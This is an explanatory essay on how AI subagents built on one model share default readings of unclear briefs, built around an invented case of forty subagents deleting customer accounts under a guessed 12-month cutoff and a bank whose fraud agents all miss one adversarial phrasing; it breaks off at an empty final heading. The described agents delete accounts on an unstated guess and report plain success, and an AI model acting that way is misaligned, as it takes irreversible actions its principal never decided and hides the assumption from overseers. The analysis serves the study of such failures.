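# Correlated default guesses among AI subagents built on one model

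## Unclear instructions, subagents and default readings

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a search engine or a database and reading the result before its next step. When a task is large, one agent, the orchestrator, often divides it and hands the parts to other agents, its subagents. The principal is the person or organisation whose wishes the work should serve. Each subagent works from a brief, which is the instruction and context it receives. Hardly any brief settles every choice the work involves, so the subagent has to guess the rest. Since the subagents of one system usually run on one model, they may all guess the same way, and a wrong guess then appears in every part of the result.

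Suppose a firm keeps its customer accounts in 40 regional databases and asks an AI system to remove the inactive accounts from all of them. The orchestrator starts one subagent per database. The firm uses "inactive" to mean 24 months without activity but has not written that down, and the model's usual reading is 12 months. Every customer who last logged in 18 months ago is at risk of having their account deleted. The figures are invented, but the set-up is close to what current products offer.

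### How a task reaches a subagent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's research feature works. When a user sends a question, the lead agent makes a plan and saves it, since a long session can overflow its context window (the text a model can take in at once). It then writes a task for each subagent and starts three to five of them together. Each subagent searches in its own context window and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings, starts more subagents if it needs more research, and then hands everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

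*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal version of the same loop and runs it for several rounds. In round *t*, every worker receives its subtask and a shared state *g*(*t*) and returns an output. The orchestrator turns all the outputs into a new state *g*(*t*+1) and sends it to every worker for the next round. From the second round on, the workers are responding to one another's outputs. The database job has only one round, and no subagent learns what the other 39 did.

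A subagent usually receives little of what the principal said. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the programming agent Claude Code, a subagent starts with a fresh context window, without the conversation between user and orchestrator, and works from the orchestrator's summary of the task. It also lacks the orchestrator's tool for asking the user questions. For developers who build their own systems, Anthropic adds that the prompt is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it has to include any decision the subagent needs. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message and may shorten it further before the user reads anything. A subagent can also start its own subagents, so a brief two levels down may be a summary of a summary.

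There are exceptions. Most Claude Code subagents load the project's standing instruction files, so a firm that had put its 24-month rule there would have closed the gap. A "fork" is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation instead of starting fresh. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming agent, copies the parent's full history by default, if Daniel Vaughan's personal blog post *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (2026) is correct. Claude Code also passes permission prompts up to the user, who might notice a 12-month cutoff in a delete command. But the user is only asked to approve the action, not to explain what "inactive" meant, and a fork can't learn the 24-month rule from the conversation if the firm never mentioned it there.

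Subagents usually all run on the same model. A Claude Code subagent uses the main conversation's model unless someone chooses another, and OpenAI's *Subagents* describes the same default for Codex. Anthropic's research system used a larger model for the lead agent and a smaller one for the subagents, so the subagents still shared a model. Codex also has an experimental feature that closely resembles the database example. It takes a spreadsheet and an instruction template, fills in the template for each row and starts one worker per row. If the template contains the word "inactive" with no number beside it, all forty briefs will too.

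In Anthropic's early trials, the lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both looked into the supply chains of 2025. The company found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

### Ambiguity and missing information

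"Research the semiconductor shortage" has at least two readings, and either would make a complete report. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long office and programming tasks, uses the term "semantic ambiguity" for requests like this, which have several valid interpretations that could each lead to a complete answer. It uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information, so that nobody can do the task properly without obtaining it. One of its examples is "Use the latest dataset", which doesn't identify the dataset or its location.

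The database job falls between the two. Pu and colleagues would count a missing threshold as missing information, under the heading "Constraint", where the agent knows what to do but lacks the specific parameters. But a subagent that lacks a file path will probably run into an error, while one that lacks a cutoff can pick 12 months, delete the accounts and report success. To that subagent, the request looks like an ambiguous one with several complete readings. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification broadly enough to cover this case, as a prompt that omits essential requirements and leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. The broader sense is more useful for subagents because what matters is whether the work can go on without the answer.

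Sometimes the omission leaves no trace in the text at all. Pu and colleagues give the request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. Take out the ages and "find all users" remains, a perfectly good task that happens to be the wrong one. They also noticed that vague wording can do more harm than a plain hole. Phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, where a complete deletion sometimes let them recognise that something was missing. "Inactive accounts" is vague wording of just this kind. (Their agents worked alone, with a simulated user in some runs, and not under an orchestrator.)

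The principal may not have an answer either. The firm in the example has 24 months in mind, so the subagents' guesses can be right or wrong. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper about choices that AI coding tools make without telling anyone, finds that the cases it records have no correct answer until a person supplies one. If nobody at the firm had ever thought about a cutoff, it would be odd to call 12 months an error, but it would still be a decision that the firm did not make.

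### What counts as an implicit assumption

Any piece of work contains countless choices that its instructions never mentioned, down to the names of variables in a program. To call all of them assumptions would make the term useless. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a paper on a tool that lists such choices next to the code a model writes, sets three conditions. A proposition is an implicit assumption of a prompt and the resulting code if

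1. the prompt does not state it;
2. the code behaves as if it were true;
3. at least one alternative would also have satisfied the prompt and would have produced meaningfully different code.

Wu calls two versions "meaningfully different" if they behave observably differently on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude. This third condition rules out the most cases, such as versions that differ only in a variable's name, which does not affect behaviour.

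Wu's main example is the prompt "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." The code a model typically writes in reply is fewer than a dozen lines long and contains at least five implicit assumptions. It stores passwords with MD5, an old hashing method that is too weak for the purpose. Its session tokens are plain random identifiers with no signature or expiry date. After three failed attempts, it raises a bare exception without a structured error message. It keeps sessions in memory rather than in a database, and it finds users by searching the list from the start. The password method meets all three conditions: the prompt doesn't specify it, the code uses it, and the stronger method bcrypt would have satisfied the prompt equally well while giving a different output for every password. A test that checks only whether users can log in would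 pass with either method. Wu calls the resulting defect "working-but-wrong".

The 12-month cutoff passes the same test. The firm's request does not specify it, the delete command uses it, and 24 months would have fitted the request just as well. An account last used 18 months ago would be deleted under the 12-month cutoff but kept under the 24-month one.

### Why a model has defaults

A language model does not hold an opinion about what "inactive" means. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The system draws one, appends it and repeats the procedure, and in this way the model gives a probability to every complete output as well. Many of those outputs differ only in phrasing or layout and follow the same reading of the brief. Adding up their probabilities gives the probability of that reading:

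*p*(*r* | *b*) = sum of *p*(*y* | *b*) over all outputs *y* that follow reading *r*,

where *b* is the brief. The reading with the highest probability is the model's default. Training sets these numbers, first on a very large body of text and then in a further stage, post-training, in which developers adjust the model towards behaviour they prefer.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, use a similar set-up for code. They draw independent samples from one model given a task description that has several feasible readings, one of which is the program the developer wanted. Two programs count as the same reading if they give the same results on every test input. When all samples follow one reading although the description allows several, Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, which is benign if the reading is the one the developer wanted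 and detrimental if it is not. One of their cases is a function that should return the maximum of a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the developer's tests required the largest whole number. Comparing the samples with one another would not reveal this error, because they all agree. The experiments had no orchestrator and no division of labour. Applying the result to subagents assumes that a model treats a brief much as it treats any other prompt, which is plausible but which Richter and Papadakis did not test.

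A model's defaults are often what the principal would have asked for. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task, left some of them out of the prompts and checked whether three models met them anyway. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7 percent) and worst on conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather (22.9 percent). Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training has built the more universal requirements into the models, and they conclude that success depends on how a specific model was post-trained. General training probably wouldn't supply a firm's private retention period. Defaults also change between model versions. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt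 didn't ask for it. These models are old, and newer ones may guess better, but a routine model upgrade could still move the cutoff in all forty databases at once.

Subagents built on one model share a probability distribution over guesses, but each draws from it separately. Suppose the model gives 12 months a probability of 0.85, 24 months 0.10 and 6 months 0.05, and the forty briefs are identical except for the name of the region. On average, 34 subagents use 12 months, 4 use 24 and 2 use 6, and the chance that all forty choose 12 is only about 0.15 percent. So the copies will almost certainly disagree somewhere, as Anthropic's three semiconductor researchers did. Anthropic also reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts. But the disagreement helps the firm little, since on average 36 databases still end up with a wrong cutoff.

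The orchestrator may notice that "inactive" needs a number and write one into the template, instead of leaving each subagent to guess. If it runs on the same model and has the same probabilities, one guess is now copied forty times. The expected number of wrong databases is still 36, but all forty are wrong with probability 0.9 and all forty are right with probability 0.1. Copying one guess also removes the few odd results that forty separate guesses would produce, which a careful orchestrator could notice if the final messages mentioned the cutoff and didn't just say that the inactive accounts were gone.

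### Three views of the shared guess

Algorithmic monoculture is the usual name for many decisions coming from one algorithm, or from algorithms with shared parts. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, trace concern about it to farming, where a single pathogen can attack a whole crop. Writers on computer security often used the comparison, and others later applied it to credit scoring and hiring.

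Those who worry about shared guesses see them as a systematic bias. Adding subagents does not dilute this bias, because each new one leans the same way, and the result follows the model's habits rather than the principal's wishes. The best-known theoretical support is Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof about competing employers. Ganesh and colleagues extend the worry to multi-agent systems, reporting that interaction can hide and amplify errors the agents share.

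Others think the shared guess is harmless or even useful. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against treating the farming analogy as proof. It examines three objections to monoculture, doubts that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and finds that considerations of agency count both for and against it. It is also easier for the firm to understand, and perhaps to repair, forty databases with one wrong cutoff than forty with a mixture of three.

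A third position is that the agreement is overstated. Independent agents would also agree fairly often, if only because some questions are easy, so any claim of excess agreement needs a null model, an assumption about how often they would agree anyway. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, find that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on the analyst's choices. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that provided the theory behind the worry.

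These views differ on four questions that evidence can help settle. The first is how often one model settles on a single reading and how often that reading is wrong. If either is rare, most of the concern disappears. The second is which way the defaults lean and how much the wording of a brief changes them. A default that a few added words can reverse is a much smaller problem than one that persists despite careful briefing. The third is whether discussion among the agents, or a mixture of different models, makes their guesses less alike. The fourth is whether it helps to ask the principal, or to have the agents state their assumptions, so that somebody at the firm sees "12 months" before the accounts are gone.

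## The case that shared guesses add up instead of cancelling

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that everyone can end up worse off for using a shared algorithm, even without a shock and even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. This is less expected than the usual worry about monoculture, which is that conditions change, the shared algorithm handles them badly, and everyone who relies on it fails at once.

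### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The candidates have true values *x*₁ > *x*₂ > … > *x*ₙ, which the firms can't see. Each firm works from a noisy version of the true ranking, with accuracy θ. It can use its own human evaluator, with accuracy θ_H, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's algorithmic ranking, with accuracy θ_A, which is the same for every customer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

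If both firms use the vendor's list, the firm that hires first gets the top name and the other gets the second. With its own evaluator, the second firm would often have ranked a different person first. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that a ranking method shows a "preference for the first position" if, whenever two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. When that holds, the second firm does better with an independent ranking than with the shared one, provided the two are equally accurate. The theorem also requires a "preference for weaker competition", meaning that a firm gains when the one hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

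If both conditions hold, then for every θ_H there is a higher θ_A at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, although the two hires together would be worth more if both firms used their own evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator when the algorithm is only as accurate as the humans, and prefers the algorithm once it is accurate enough. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either, so when both firms use the algorithm, each earns exactly what its own evaluator would earn against a rival with the algorithm. Its own evaluator would earn more against a rival with a human evaluator, because that rival would be weaker competition, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms adopt it even though they would still be better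 off without it.

The theorem shows that a shared algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that the harm is large. The losses in the worked examples are small. With three candidates and bell-shaped noise, the two hires can be worth about 4 percent less than with human evaluators. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected gain drops from about 0.552 to 0.551. The result also depends on the kind of noise. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard ranking model, sharing has no effect. With 15 candidates and another kind of noise, a copy of the rival's ranking can beat an independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

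### From competing firms to subagents

Much of this does not carry over to subagents. The trap needs at least two owners with separate interests, but the forty subagents in the database job don't compete for anything, and none of them chose its model to get ahead of the others. The errors also differ. In the hiring model, random noise keeps a ranking from matching the true order, so reducing the noise makes the ranking more accurate. A language model that reads "inactive" as 12 months errs in a particular direction, and reducing the noise would make it repeat that error more consistently.

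One part of the argument applies even to a single decision-maker. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a hiring committee with two posts to fill. It ranks the candidates and hires the first. For the second post, it can hire the second name on the list, or meet again the next day, draw up a fresh ranking and hire the best person left. If the preference for the first position holds, it should meet again. Similarly, an orchestrator that wants two suppliers or two promising research leads might do better with the top picks of two subagents than with the top two of one. But the gain depends on the second ranking being independent of the first, and two runs of one model are independent only in their random draws.

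Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, shifted attention from the firms to the people they judge, and from identical algorithms to algorithms with parts in common. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, will more often fail the same people. They measure this with a ratio:

*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates).

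If two systems each fail 10 percent of people independently, about 1 percent of people will be failed by both. If the actual share is 5 percent, *H* is 5.

To test the effect of sharing training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models for several prediction tasks on credit and census records. The models either all learned from the same sample of records or each learned from a separate sample from the same source. With some exceptions, the models that shared records made errors on more of the same people, even though average error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions.

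Tests of shared models gave mixed results, and the overlap in failures depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Bommasani and colleagues expected failures to overlap more when the finished systems kept more of a common foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In their image experiments, contrary to the prediction, failures overlapped most among systems that used no foundation model. They suspect that these systems had all learned the quirks of one small dataset. In the language experiments, failures overlapped most when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, as predicted. But a method that keeps 99.92 percent of the parameters produced about as much overlap as one that changes all of them.

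Subagents usually run the model without adaptation, so they share all their parameters and differ only in their briefs, their tools and the random draws. Bommasani and colleagues start from the corresponding case in hiring, where every company runs the same deterministic system with the same criteria and every applicant therefore gets the same answer everywhere. With subagents, the harm falls on a different party. A job applicant may be assessed by every employer's algorithm, but a customer of the firm probably appears in only one of the forty databases, and it is the firm that is affected by all forty subagents.

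### What averaging removes

Suppose that subagent *i* has to guess a number, such as a cutoff in months. Its guess is

*g*ᵢ = *m* + *b* + *e*ᵢ,

where *m* is what the principal meant, *b* (no longer the brief, as in the earlier formula) is the gap between the model's average guess and *m*, and *e*ᵢ is noise from that subagent's own random draws. The noise averages zero and has variance σ². The mean of *n* guesses is

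*m* + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*,

and its expected squared error is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Adding subagents shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first exactly as it was.

In the database job, *m* is 24 months and *b* is minus 12. If there were no shared error and the subagents' cutoffs scattered around 24 months with a standard deviation of 6, the average of forty cutoffs would typically land within about a month of 24, since 6/√40 is 0.95. With the shared error added to the same scatter, one subagent has a typical error of 13.4 months (the square root of 144 + 36), and the average of forty has a typical error of 12.0. The thirty-nine extra subagents reduce the typical error by 1.4 months, and mostly provide a very precise estimate of the model's default.

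In this job, each database keeps its own cutoff, so errors cancel only in the totals. Suppose each database has 100 accounts for every month of inactivity. If every subagent uses 12 months, each one deletes 1,200 accounts that the firm wanted to keep, or 48,000 in all. If the guesses instead varied independently around 24 months, some databases would lose too many accounts and others too few. The total number deleted would typically be off by about 3,800, even though roughly 9,600 accounts would be wrongly deleted and as many wrongly kept. Independence would bring the total closer to what the firm wanted, but it wouldn't do much for customers in a region whose cutoff was too short.

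The comparison also makes independence look slightly better than it should, because 12 months is a bigger error than 6 to begin with. Holding the size of the error constant isolates the effect of sharing more fairly. Across *n* databases, independent errors of typical size *s* add up to about *s*√*n*, whereas a shared error of that size adds up to *sn*. For 6-month errors in forty databases, the total is about 38 database-months if the errors are independent and 240 if they are shared.

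### How many agents forty copies are worth

Survey statisticians have long faced a similar problem, since twenty people from one street tell you less about a town than twenty people from all over it. The usual correction, which goes back to a 1965 book by Leslie Kish, converts correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes by a language model. Let each error have variance *s*² and let every pair of errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the mean contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², all divided by *n*²:

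Var(mean) = *s*² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

A mean of *k* independent errors has variance *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.6, forty agents count as 40/24.4, or about 1.6, independent agents. That number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is 1.67 here, however large *n* becomes, so forty thousand agents would hardly improve on forty.

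Values of this order occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. At that correlation, the nine are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. The last four judges together added only 0.22 of a vote. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them worth about 1.6 votes. Both results come from panels of models classifying the same items, not from teams of subagents with separate jobs.

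The ceiling depends on *r* staying fixed as the team grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same correction to agents that have already exchanged messages, and models the correlation as a power of team size. If the correlation falls as a team grows, the ceiling rises.

The formula is easy to misread when all the agents are copies. If forty copies get the same brief and don't communicate, they draw their guesses separately, so one subagent's distance from the model's average doesn't help predict another's. Within that brief the correlation is zero and the effective number is forty. But all forty guesses scatter around the same wrong centre, and the formula has no term for this shared error. *PACE* (2026), a paper on coordination among language-model agents, likewise distinguishes correlation within one run of an item from correlation that comes from the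 item itself. The first kind should be about zero in the opening round, before the agents interact, and *PACE* uses this as a check on its method.

The correlation appears when we look across many briefs. The shared error *b* differs from one brief to the next, and all the copies move with it. If *b* averages zero over the briefs and has variance τ², the correlation between two copies' errors is

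*r* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

An *r* of 0.6 means that three fifths of the variance comes from which brief the agents received and two fifths from chance. Putting this *r* into the variance formula gives τ² + σ²/*n*, the earlier expression with τ² in place of *b*². With noise of 6 months, an *r* of 0.6 corresponds to shared errors of about 7.3 months, too long for some briefs and too short for others.

A correlation only measures movement around the average, so it misses a constant bias, such as a model guessing shorter cutoffs than its principals want in every task. Copies that are all correct also agree, so someone who correlates answers instead of errors may mistake accuracy for dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this mistake by grouping items by their true state before computing the correlation. Two models that reason by default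 looked much more correlated than the others before this grouping, but the difference disappeared afterwards.

### When a vote makes things worse

Some systems give several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose a brief has two readings and each of 11 agents independently chooses the intended one with probability 0.3. The chance that at least six of them choose it, making the majority right, is about 8 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single agent. With 41 agents, the chance is below 1 percent. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them if each is more often right than wrong. In this example each agent is more often wrong, so the effect is reversed and the majority is less reliable than a single agent.

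The vote does so badly in this example because the agents are fully independent. A vote among copies selects the model's default reading and discards the occasional reading that was right by luck. Under semantic collapse, when every copy gives the same reading, a vote changes nothing. If every copy were right on the same 30 percent of briefs and wrong on the rest, the majority would be right 30 percent of the time, just like a single agent. Voting helps on briefs where the intended reading is the likelier one, so its overall value depends on how common those briefs are.

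*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a related problem in machine learning theory. It asks how likely *k* classifiers trained from one dataset are to all get a given case wrong. If the failures come from randomness in training, then under certain conditions rerunning the training on the same data makes a joint failure exponentially less likely as *k* grows. But if the dataset happens to contain nobody from some small group of qualified people, every classifier may reject that group, and reruns hardly help. More data does help, though in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

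Subagents built on one model share even more than these classifiers do, because they come from a single training run and differ only in sampling. The firm's unwritten 24-month rule is like the missing group, and sampling the model more times won't supply it. A subagent will occasionally guess 24 months by chance, but nothing will identify that guess as the right one.

### Who holds this view about AI agents

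Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit, call this problem "monoculture collapse". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists it among six ways in which a group of agents within one organisation can fail. They use the term for agents that fail together on the same inputs because their underlying models are the same or similar and so have the same blind spots. They distinguish it from conformity, where agents persuade each other of an error, because monoculture collapse can happen without the agents communicating. Their table of common set-ups marks the orchestrator with specialised delegates as exposed to it.

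Reid and colleagues give the example of an invented bank with five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters discover a phrasing that the base model misclassifies. All five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues also accept, in a footnote, that agents who vote or average their outputs can correct individual errors. This is compatible with the example because voting and averaging address the individual errors *e*ᵢ, while the fraudsters exploit the shared error *b*.

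*Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer from Gradient Institute, says monoculture collapse was "largely a theoretical concern" when the 2025 report came out, but argues that evidence has since begun to confirm it. It advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. This advice is sensible for the fraud example but would help less with the database job, where no one asks the forty subagents to agree on anything and their cutoffs may never appear side by side.

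The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by independent experts, is more cautious. It describes a lead agent that assigns parts of a literature review to subagents, and says that agents with the same base model or the same tools "may also exhibit correlated failures", but that empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems remains limited. The two sources also overlap. According to *Scaling Sameness*, the international report cited Gradient's work, and a notice by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, names the institute among the Australian contributors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats a call by the Cooperative AI Foundation for methods to detect correlated and compounding failures, which is mainly a request for evidence.

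*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, a preregistered experiment with 18,000 missions. In each mission, one agent handed its work to a second, and the researchers scored both by fixed rules rather than using a model as judge. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90.0 percent of the missions in which either did. The correlation was 0.916, so by the formula above the pair counted as 1.04 agents. With each agent failing in 10 percent of missions, independent failures would coincide in 1 percent of missions, while a 90 percent overlap means both fail in about 9.5 percent. Replacing the second agent with a different model significantly reduced the association.

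This is good evidence that copies break rules together, but somewhat weaker evidence that they share guesses, because the failures were breaches of an explicit rule rather than misreadings of an open instruction. The second agent also received the first one's work, so some failures may have carried over, although the drop with a different model suggests that this doesn't explain all of them. Forty subagents working in parallel on separate databases could behave differently.

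### The same default for many principals

The harm described so far falls on one principal, but Bommasani and colleagues are concerned with society as a whole. They argue that foundation models are so expensive to train that developers have to reuse them widely to recover the cost. If a whole field builds on one or a few models, any quirk that survives adaptation will appear across the field, and the same people will be disadvantaged again and again. In 2022, they cited early signs of this reliance. BERT, a language model, had been downloaded 24 million times in a month, and hundreds of applications used GPT-3.

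The argument extends to default readings, though it was not originally made about them. Suppose a hundred companies each ask their own agents to remove inactive accounts without specifying a cutoff. A hundred administrators would probably have chosen a range of cutoffs. If the companies all use one model, most will end up at 12 months, and someone who logs in every 18 months may lose an account at nearly all of them. No company decided on that standard, and each one sees only its own deletions.

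Whether this amounts to an injustice depends on the case. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some applicants must be rejected by every employer if there are more applicants than jobs, and their experiments with shared models don't settle how strong the effect would be. But if the effect is real, it may be hard to notice. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the losses from monoculture can persist at a low level without a sudden failure that draws attention to them, and reports of success from a hundred account clean-ups would look normal.

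## The case that shared guesses are harmless or useful

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan defend monoculture, mainly in hiring, against critics who say that if one firm's algorithm rejects a person, every other firm's will too. They reply that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. If firms hire in turn from one shared list, the runner-up at the first firm is the top candidate at the second. A mixture of algorithms fills the same number of jobs, so it leaves out the same number of people, though perhaps different ones.

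They also doubt that a mixture of algorithms protects disadvantaged groups. Ninety different algorithms can shut out a group even if none of them ranks its members last. Somebody who comes second on all ninety lists still gets no job, because every firm hires the person at the top of its own list. On agency, a single algorithm gives people a single system to game, but it also takes away the advantage of those who have the means to send out more applications.

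The reply about jobs depends on a fixed number of places, but each of the hundred companies in the earlier example deletes every account past its cutoff, however many there are. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would have a better chance of getting in somewhere under a mixture. They also point out that nothing stops every film award from going to the same actor. Similarly, all hundred companies can delete the account of a customer who logs in every 18 months, so Hedden and Raghavan's defence doesn't remove that worry.

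### Pooling what many algorithms know

Hedden and Raghavan grant that a single algorithm can waste information that several independent ones would supply, as in the two-firm hiring model, but the independent algorithms could be combined into one. To test this, they simulated a pool of 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm's score was the candidate's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the monoculture, all firms shared one noisy score per candidate. In the mixture, each firm had its own score, and in the combined version all firms shared the average of those separate scores. The hires were best with the combined algorithm, nearly as good with the mixture, and somewhat worse with the ordinary monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining may be impractical, because someone would have to reproduce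 the work behind every separate algorithm.

They find a second drawback in exploration, which they think is perhaps the most compelling objection. If people arrive one after another at two slot machines and each plays the one with the better record so far, an unlucky start may lead them to abandon the better machine and never learn their mistake. This happens more often when everyone sees one shared record than when several groups keep separate records, because each group has its own chance of getting past the bad start. In a simulation of repeated hiring with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate algorithms again did better than an ordinary shared one. A shared algorithm that began with everyone's information was even better at hiring good people, and produced about as much information for the market as the separate algorithms did.

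The combined algorithm helps much less when the problem is a misread intention. It performs best in the simulation because the scores vary independently around each candidate's real value, but forty subagents on one model share an error that averaging can't remove. To make the combination work, the orchestrator would need sources with different information about the firm, such as old support tickets, a retention policy or the administrator who has always done the job by hand.

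The objection about exploration is also weaker in the database job. A person at a slot machine sees whether it pays, but a subagent that tries 24 months gets the same confirmation from the database as one that tries 12, so the firm would learn nothing from forty different guesses about which is right. In research, a subagent can often see whether a lead has produced anything, so the benefit of exploring is lost if all the subagents follow the same lead.

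### Parts that have to fit together

Some practical support for shared guesses comes from *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), a post warning against using many agents, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In Yan's hypothetical example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

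Yan thinks copying the original request into both briefs would not be enough. In a real product, the user and the orchestrator have probably exchanged many messages by then, and the orchestrator has looked things up that affect how to read the request. Yan therefore recommends giving subagents the full history. Even then, the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Yan states the principle as "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results," and recommends that one agent do the whole job in sequence by default.

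The game is an invented example, and Yan doesn't say how often such clashes happen. Ten months later, Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now runs several agents on one task but generally lets only one write code, while the others search, review or advise. According to the post, systems in which many agents write in parallel are still little used, and their agents still make conflicting choices.

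If conflicting guesses are the problem, subagents that guess alike should have less of it. How much less depends on the strength of the default. The chance that two copies follow the same reading is the sum of the squared probabilities of the readings. With the earlier figures of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it is

0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.735.

If three readings were equally likely, the copies would agree with probability 0.333, so the shared default more than doubles the agreement. But two parts of a program may have to agree on many decisions. If the copies make ten such decisions separately, with these same odds, all ten match only 4.6 percent of the time. If the default had a probability of 0.99 on each, all ten would match about 82 percent of the time. Unless the defaults are very strong, then, using the same model is a poor substitute for giving the copies the same decisions.

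An orchestrator that makes one guess and writes it into every brief removes the conflict completely. This helps most when a job fails unless every part is right. Suppose the firm meant 12 months, and each guess has a 0.85 probability of being 12 months. Forty separate guesses would almost never all be right, but one guess copied into all forty briefs would be right 85 percent of the time. The advantage reverses for a job that needs only one success, such as forty subagents looking for the cause of a bug. Separate guesses would almost certainly include a right one, while a single copied guess would still be wrong 15 percent of the time. The farming comparison fits this second kind of job better, since a farmer is glad if even part of the crop survives a disease.

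Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) distinguishes agents that change a shared environment, such as several copies of Claude editing one code repository, from research agents that leave behind nothing that affects the others. The database job doesn't fit fully into either group. The forty regional databases don't interfere with one another, so different cutoffs would cause no technical conflict, but the firm may still need one rule. With forty cutoffs, it couldn't tell customers how long an unused account lasts or compare the number of inactive accounts between regions, and its support staff would need to look up the rule for each complaint. Using the same wrong cutoff everywhere would avoid these problems, but it would delete too many accounts.

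Forty different cutoffs may be better or worse than one wrong cutoff, depending on what the firm values. Copying one guess to every database doesn't change the expected number of wrong databases, so any benefit the firm gets from consistency is a reason to copy. But if the shared guess is wrong, every database is wrong, including the few that separate guesses would usually have got right. A firm that could recover from losing its customers in some regions, but not in all of them, might prefer separate guesses despite the confusion.

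The 2026 post also argues that copies are less alike in their errors than people assume. Cognition has one agent review code that another wrote, and Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58 percent of them severe. The method works best when the reviewer has not seen the writer's context. Yan concludes that two agents on one model are not biased the way a person checking their own work would be, and that training is now good enough to make any remaining shared bias a minor concern. The bug counts don't establish this, because they include only bugs the reviewer found, and a shared blind spot would consist of bugs that both agents missed. The post also makes no comparison with a reviewer built on another model. A reviewer without the writer's context also can't know about the 24-month rule.

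### Agreeing without communication

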